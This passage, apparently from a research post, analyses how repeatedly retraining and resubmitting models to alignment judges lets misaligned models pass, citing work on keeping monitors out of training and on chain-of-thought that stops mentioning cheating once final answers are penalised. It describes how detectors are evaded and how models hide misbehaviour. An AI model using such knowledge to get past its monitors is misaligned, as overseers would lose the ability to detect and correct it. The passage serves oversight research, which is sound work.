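| Allows five, then uses a second judge with independent errors | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| Allows five, then uses a second judge that passes 60% of the misaligned models that got past the first | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| Allows five, but each rework really fixes half of the misaligned models that failed | 3.3% | Almost none |

The easiest remedy is to limit resubmissions. Nearly every aligned model that failed by bad luck will pass within two attempts, so further attempts mostly help misaligned models. But a limit works only if the developer counts attempts honestly, and a developer could describe a slightly altered model as a new candidate.

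Developers would do better to keep the earlier failures on record and use them in the decision. In the example, about 27% of the models that pass on the second attempt are misaligned, compared with more than 99.9% of those that pass only on the fifth, though the last verdict is a pass either way. A developer who believes that a rework has fixed the fault should therefore have evidence besides the new pass.

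Testing a model on new scenarios helps when it has learned how to behave in particular ones, since it can't have trained on scenarios that didn't exist yet. New scenarios do little about a fault that the judge wouldn't recognise in any scenario. If the developer ignores past results, a new test can even help a misaligned model by giving it another opportunity to pass by chance.

Keeping a judge out of training addresses the problem more directly. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi argues that developers should never train on the method they use to check whether a model is misbehaving. Cundy and Gleave are more willing to use detectors in training, but they still recommend separate monitoring that is never used in training.

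Holding a judge back from training has a drawback, because a judge good enough to hold back might also have been useful for training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers could study ways of removing misalignment by repeatedly testing against a detector, or even training against it, and that this would be more useful with a more robust detector. The Alignment Forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve, and that how well a developer can still measure alignment depends on the reserved ones. A sensible division is to train with measures that are hard to satisfy dishonestly, such as whether a program passes hidden tests, and to reserve those that a model could satisfy by changing what it writes.

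Training on final answers can remove the evidence that a chain-of-thought judge needs, even if the developer keeps the judge itself out of training. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final answer that it had cheated. The model's reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too, although the penalty never applied to the reasoning.

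If the developer retrains and resubmits a model each time it fails the judge reserved for release, that judge becomes part of the selection process too. In the example, allowing five attempts at an independent second judge as well would raise the misaligned share from 1.5% to 4.8%. When a release judge finds a fault, the developer may therefore need a different judge to check the repair.

Using different judges for training and release helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. In the table, shared errors triple the misaligned share. Models from different companies often share errors, so choosing a judge from another company isn't enough. The release judge should preferably use different evidence, such as command logs if the training judge read the final answers.

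Developers should also measure the overlap after training, because training against one judge may teach a model to get past others. They could train a model with a planted flaw against one detection method, then measure how often the flaw still appears and how well the other methods detect it. If the flaw becomes rarer and the other methods still catch what remains, the training has helped. If those methods also start to miss it, the developer can no longer rely on the training judge or on the judges it uses for release decisions.
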